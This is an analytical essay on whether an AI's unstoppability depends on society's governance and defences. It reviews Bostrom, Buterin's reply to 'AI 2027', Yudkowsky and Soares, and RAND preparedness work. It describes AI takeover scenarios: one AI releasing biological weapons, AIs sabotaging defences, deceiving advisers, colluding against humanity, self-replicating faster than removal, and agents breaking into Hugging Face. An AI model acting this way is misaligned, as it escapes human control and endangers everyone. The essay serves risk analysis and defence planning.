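Critch and Krueger define an AI as prepotent "relative to humanity", which allows the threshold to move with governance and defence. Humanity isn't a fixed standard, because the same eight billion people could be much better or worse equipped to stop an AI. The paper's example of a virus that overwhelms its host's immune system also fits, since a vaccine can save the host without altering the virus.

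Governance matters even on the original reading, which assumes that everyone already agrees to stop the AI. Sudden agreement doesn't create a register of data centres, trained inspectors or power stations that people can run by hand. These exist on the day of the crisis only if somebody paid for them years earlier. Earlier governance therefore affects whether an AI counts as unstoppable on both readings. The feasibility reading also depends on how well institutions work together at the time.

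### Vulnerable worlds and adapted ones

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether some technology would by default destroy any civilisation that invented it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but there may be a black one, which would be such a technology. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and he calls this luck.

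His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

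The word "unless" makes the claim depend on both the technology and the world it appears in. The easy bomb would devastate a semi-anarchic world, but perhaps not one with very close policing. In Bostrom's account, vulnerabilities also open and close over time. The vulnerability to easy bombs opens when somebody discovers how to make them, and closes if people find an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage or lose the technology needed to make the bombs.

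An AI design could likewise gain or lose prepotence before anyone deploys it. For example, it might be prepotent if somebody released it in 2032, but not if they waited until 2036, when better defences were in place.

Bostrom's threshold differs from the unstoppability condition, since a disaster could kill 15% of humanity in a day and then end by itself. His general remedies are drastic, because they require far more surveillance and much stronger global governance.

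*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers more ordinary measures. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. It compares this to speed limits and safety campaigns, which helped reduce pedestrian deaths.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptations into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. If the danger is that AI takes over important decisions, governments could restrict automation in high-stakes jobs, require humans to approve certain decisions, and remove harmful AI systems from critical roles. They offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about their effectiveness.

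Only some adaptations make an AI easier to stop. Compensating the victims of a cyberattack reduces the harm but doesn't make the AI that caused it easier to stop. Backup power for hospitals can make an AI easier to stop if there is a limit on the harm people will accept in stopping it, because a government could shut down the grid with fewer deaths. Keeping an AI away from the computers and money it needs lowers g directly.

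Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as AI becomes cheaper to build. They cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments will find it much harder to watch thousands of small developers than a few large ones.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

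Chin and colleagues define control, without mentioning AI, as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires "requisite variety", an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It means having enough different responses, with enough strength and speed, to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. A heating system that copes with mild weather may be too weak for a blizzard, and one that measures the temperature once a year will respond too slowly in any weather.

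Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, what it can do, from its effective variety, what it will do. A powerful heating system's effective variety is lower if its settings never let it run at full power. The original and feasibility readings differ in a similar way. The original reading counts every response humanity could make if it agreed, while the feasibility reading counts only those that institutions would manage to use. A new defensive tool adds to the responses humanity could make, and a law that lets a regulator use the tool without a year of hearings adds to those that institutions would manage to use.

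People can lose this balance if they have fewer responses, for instance because long use of AI has weakened their skills or a company has dismissed staff whom AI couldn't replace. They can also lose it if they face more disturbances, as when AI-generated evidence overwhelms courts or fake papers overwhelm research journals. Either can happen when more people use the same AI, even if its capabilities stay the same.

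### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

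In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks that if one AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

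He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of three, and boosting immunity in the lungs and airways by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18, which would wipe out even a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to 15 others.

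Buterin offers these factors as rough guesses, and they multiply only if the measures work independently and nearly everyone adopts them. He accepts that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But he argues that a defence doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail, even in part.

He expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because developers with powerful bug-finding tools could remove flaws before releasing their software. His evidence includes a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool. That is weak support for a forecast about superintelligent attackers, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

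Buterin's defences also work only if the leading AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate the world's information so completely that nobody tries to resist. To protect people from persuasion, he suggests giving them AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests. He concludes that people can change whether the leading AI could easily eliminate everyone else.

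### If no defence would be good enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that once AI is capable enough, better governance and defence no longer make it stoppable. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can predict how. Similarly, someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

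In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that even without superintelligence, AI systems with human-like skills would be "a civilization-level problem" if they wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. This condition is relational because it compares the AI population with the human one. His conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because a civilisation can survive a problem of that scale.

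The case against defence is that an attacker can look for the weakest point, including points nobody else has thought of, whereas defenders have to cover everything. If people block nine out of ten routes to disaster, a capable AI will take the tenth. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Buterin shows that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion might each fail, but a superintelligence could use a method he didn't consider.

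The AI that people need to defend against might also be the one building their defences. Kokotajlo (2025) and others raise this objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the first superintelligent systems are untrustworthy and have used their lead to prevent rivals from appearing, so nobody else can build the sensors or the loyal assistants. The leading AI can also sabotage whatever would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, adds that several untrustworthy superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

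Whether an AI is unstoppable can depend on the world as well as on the AI. Let a*(W) be the lowest level of capability at which an AI would be unstoppable in world W. Buterin claims that better defences raise a*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a* has a ceiling, beyond which an AI would win in any world humans could build. Both claims can be true. If they are, an AI above the ceiling would be unstoppable however good the world's defences were, but an AI below it could be stoppable in one world and unstoppable in another.

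The state of the world may matter even for a superintelligence, because it would need machinery to replace the people who maintain its hardware. It could take over that work faster in a world with a hundred million general-purpose robots than in one with a few thousand. Even if it could trick people into building the robots or invent something better, as Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, the time it needed would still depend partly on the factories that already existed.

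The more practical question is how much time better defences would buy. If capability doubles at a steady rate, and a defence multiplies the capability an AI needs by k, then:

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

If better defences meant that an AI needed eight times the capability to be unstoppable, they would delay such an AI by a year if capability doubled every four months, but by only three months if it doubled every month. So people who expect very fast progress can accept that unstoppability depends on the defences as well as the AI, and still think that defence hardly matters.

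Fast progress would also make a small lead more valuable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate increases, the leader pulls further ahead. For example, an AI with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

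In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo predicts that defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead, and expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems manageable, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. They disagree about how quickly an AI could turn its intelligence into factories and weapons, but Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that slower progress would leave more room for defence.

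In the discussion, Yudkowsky objects by asking why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive AI is supposed to keep up. He adds that governments didn't stop risky virus research even after Covid-19. These are reasons to doubt that people will build defences in time, but they concern how people behave, not how capable AI could become.

### Capability without power

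The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes an AI's capability from its power to affect the world. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, and think resilient institutions can keep control of it by limiting what it may do, monitoring it and preparing for failures. On this view, an AI could become far more capable without becoming unstoppable, as long as people didn't give it power.

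This holds for any AI that acts only through channels people have opened and can close. It is less reassuring for an AI that takes access for itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Companies also have reasons to hand over power, because an agent that needs approval for every action saves them less work.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason to expect resilience to decline without deliberate effort. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small failures can combine in unforeseen ways, and people have little time to understand or correct them. Much of the promise of AI agents comes from adding them to systems that already work like this, and agents act very fast. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites,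 almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue more convincingly that people could build the world they describe than that people can count on it. Much more capable systems may remain stoppable if companies wait to give agents power until they have manual alternatives. But if companies give agents power faster than they learn to supervise them, existing AI systems become harder to stop.

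### Building the ability to respond

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that governments and companies have no common framework for analysing a loss of control, no consensus on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. They recommend that governments and companies agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, and protect employees who report dangers. They also want developers to hold regular drills and prepare quick, flexible containment measures.

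These proposals would help at different points in the example of the copied AI. Earlier detection would leave responders with fewer copies to delete at the start, drills would help them act sooner, and containment measures would raise the removal rate. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The same problem arises in the example, where responders who can delete 200 copies a day succeed against 1,000 copies but fail against 2,000.

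Researchers at MIRI have examined the technical means governments would need to halt dangerous AI activity, including ways to track advanced chips and monitor their use. MIRI takes the most pessimistic view of defence, and if no defence would stop a superintelligence, it makes sense to prepare to stop people from building one. Such a halt prevents a prepotent AI from being released, but the AI would be just as prepotent if somebody released it anyway. The same tools could also help against an AI below the ceiling, because officials who know where the chips are can find its copies sooner.

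Governments also need to be able to reach one another. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to Beijing before the crisis began, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel might save days in working out who is responsible and agreeing on a response. How much it helps will depend on who answers and whether they have the authority to shut anything down.

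*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' military AI, without restricting the pace of progress. It deals mainly with conflict between states, though some of the same preparations might help against an AI that nobody controls. Buterin wants better defences too, but he also favours slowing the most dangerous progress, probably through a treaty on advanced hardware, to give the defences time to develop. If g rises as quickly as m, a government that invests only in defence will stay just as close to losing.

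A country might pay for some of this out of self-interest. Jackson argues that success in the competition over AI depends on the benefit left after accidents and disruption. To use invented numbers, suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $60 billion of it to AI failures. Another starts two years later with the same gains but loses only $20 billion a year. The second country's total net gain matches the first's four years after the first started, and is larger from then on. Protection against ordinary accidents may not be enough against an AI that is trying to spread, but backups, isolated networks and staff who can work without AI would be useful in both cases.

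### Defences that fail or change hands

A defence that relies on AI may fail exactly when people need it. Kokotajlo imagines a company whose leading AI funds many impressive defensive projects but neglects the ones that would stop it from taking over. Davidson suggests a test in which the company asks the AI for the 50 most promising projects and has human experts write their own list. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI missed, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts the test would settle much, because people would disagree about whether the omission was sinister or reasonable.

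Central control creates a different danger. Suppose one official holds the only key to a switch that turns off the country's data centres, and has a 5% chance of having been corrupted and so misusing the key or refusing to use it when needed. Now suppose five officials hold keys and the switch requires any three of them. If each official independently has the same 5% chance of having been corrupted, the chance that corrupted officials control the outcome falls to about 0.1%. But if all five rely on the same AI for advice and it deceives them all, dividing control among them adds very little protection.

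Buterin argues that security should stay decentralised because a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences and use them to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo shares this preference when both are possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical. He thinks the most powerful AI at any time has to be trustworthy, however well people protect themselves against the others.

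People can also misuse a switch. Egypt's government cut off the internet in 2011 to protect itself from protesters, and a government with a quick way to turn off data centres could cut off its opponents' newspapers and banks. Bostrom's remedies carry this risk on a larger scale, since a system that watched everyone closely enough to stop anyone from making an easily built bomb could also stop every protest. He says his argument doesn't settle whether such a system would be desirable. The risk of abuse also weakens the protection, because people who expect a government to abuse the switch will resist building it or find ways around it.

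### Dating prepotence in a changing world

A forecast of when AI will become prepotent depends on how defences change as well as on how AI improves. Suppose the copies of the most capable AI could grow at 10% a day at the start of 2030, and this rate rises by two percentage points each year. Responders can remove 14% of the copies a day at that time. The date on which growth overtakes removal then depends on what happens to the defences:

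| Change in the removal rate | When AI becomes unstoppable |
|---|---|
| Falls by one point a year | 2031 |
| Stays the same | 2032 |
| Rises by one point a year | 2034 |
| Rises by two points a year | Never |

All four rows have the same AI at every date. An AI that never improved could also become unstoppable. If its growth rate stayed at 12% while the removal rate fell from 14% by one point a year because companies had dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it, growth would overtake removal after two years.

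A forecaster therefore has to describe the world as well as the AI. The description should include how many computers and robots the AI could reach, whether people could run essential services without it, how quickly they would notice it, and whether their defences depend on AI from the same company. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (2025)* attempts to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI. It first specifies what the society should be resilient to, then identifies the capacities and resources likely to make a difference. A single resilience score would hide which threats were considered, since a country could be well prepared for power cuts but badly prepared for persuasion.

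Forecasters also shouldn't assume that defences will stay the same while AI improves, an assumption Buterin criticises in "AI 2027". The same progress that helps an attacker can produce better sensors and safer software. But forecasters can't assume that defences will keep pace either, because somebody has to pay for them, install them and make sure the attacker doesn't control them.

Forecasters who are unsure how well defended the world will be can give each possibility a probability. Suppose the chance of prepotent AI by 2040 is 10% in a well-defended world and 40% in a poorly defended one. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of good defences should put the overall chance at 31%. If governments then agree on serious preparations, and she raises the chance of good defences to 60%, her forecast falls to 22%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.
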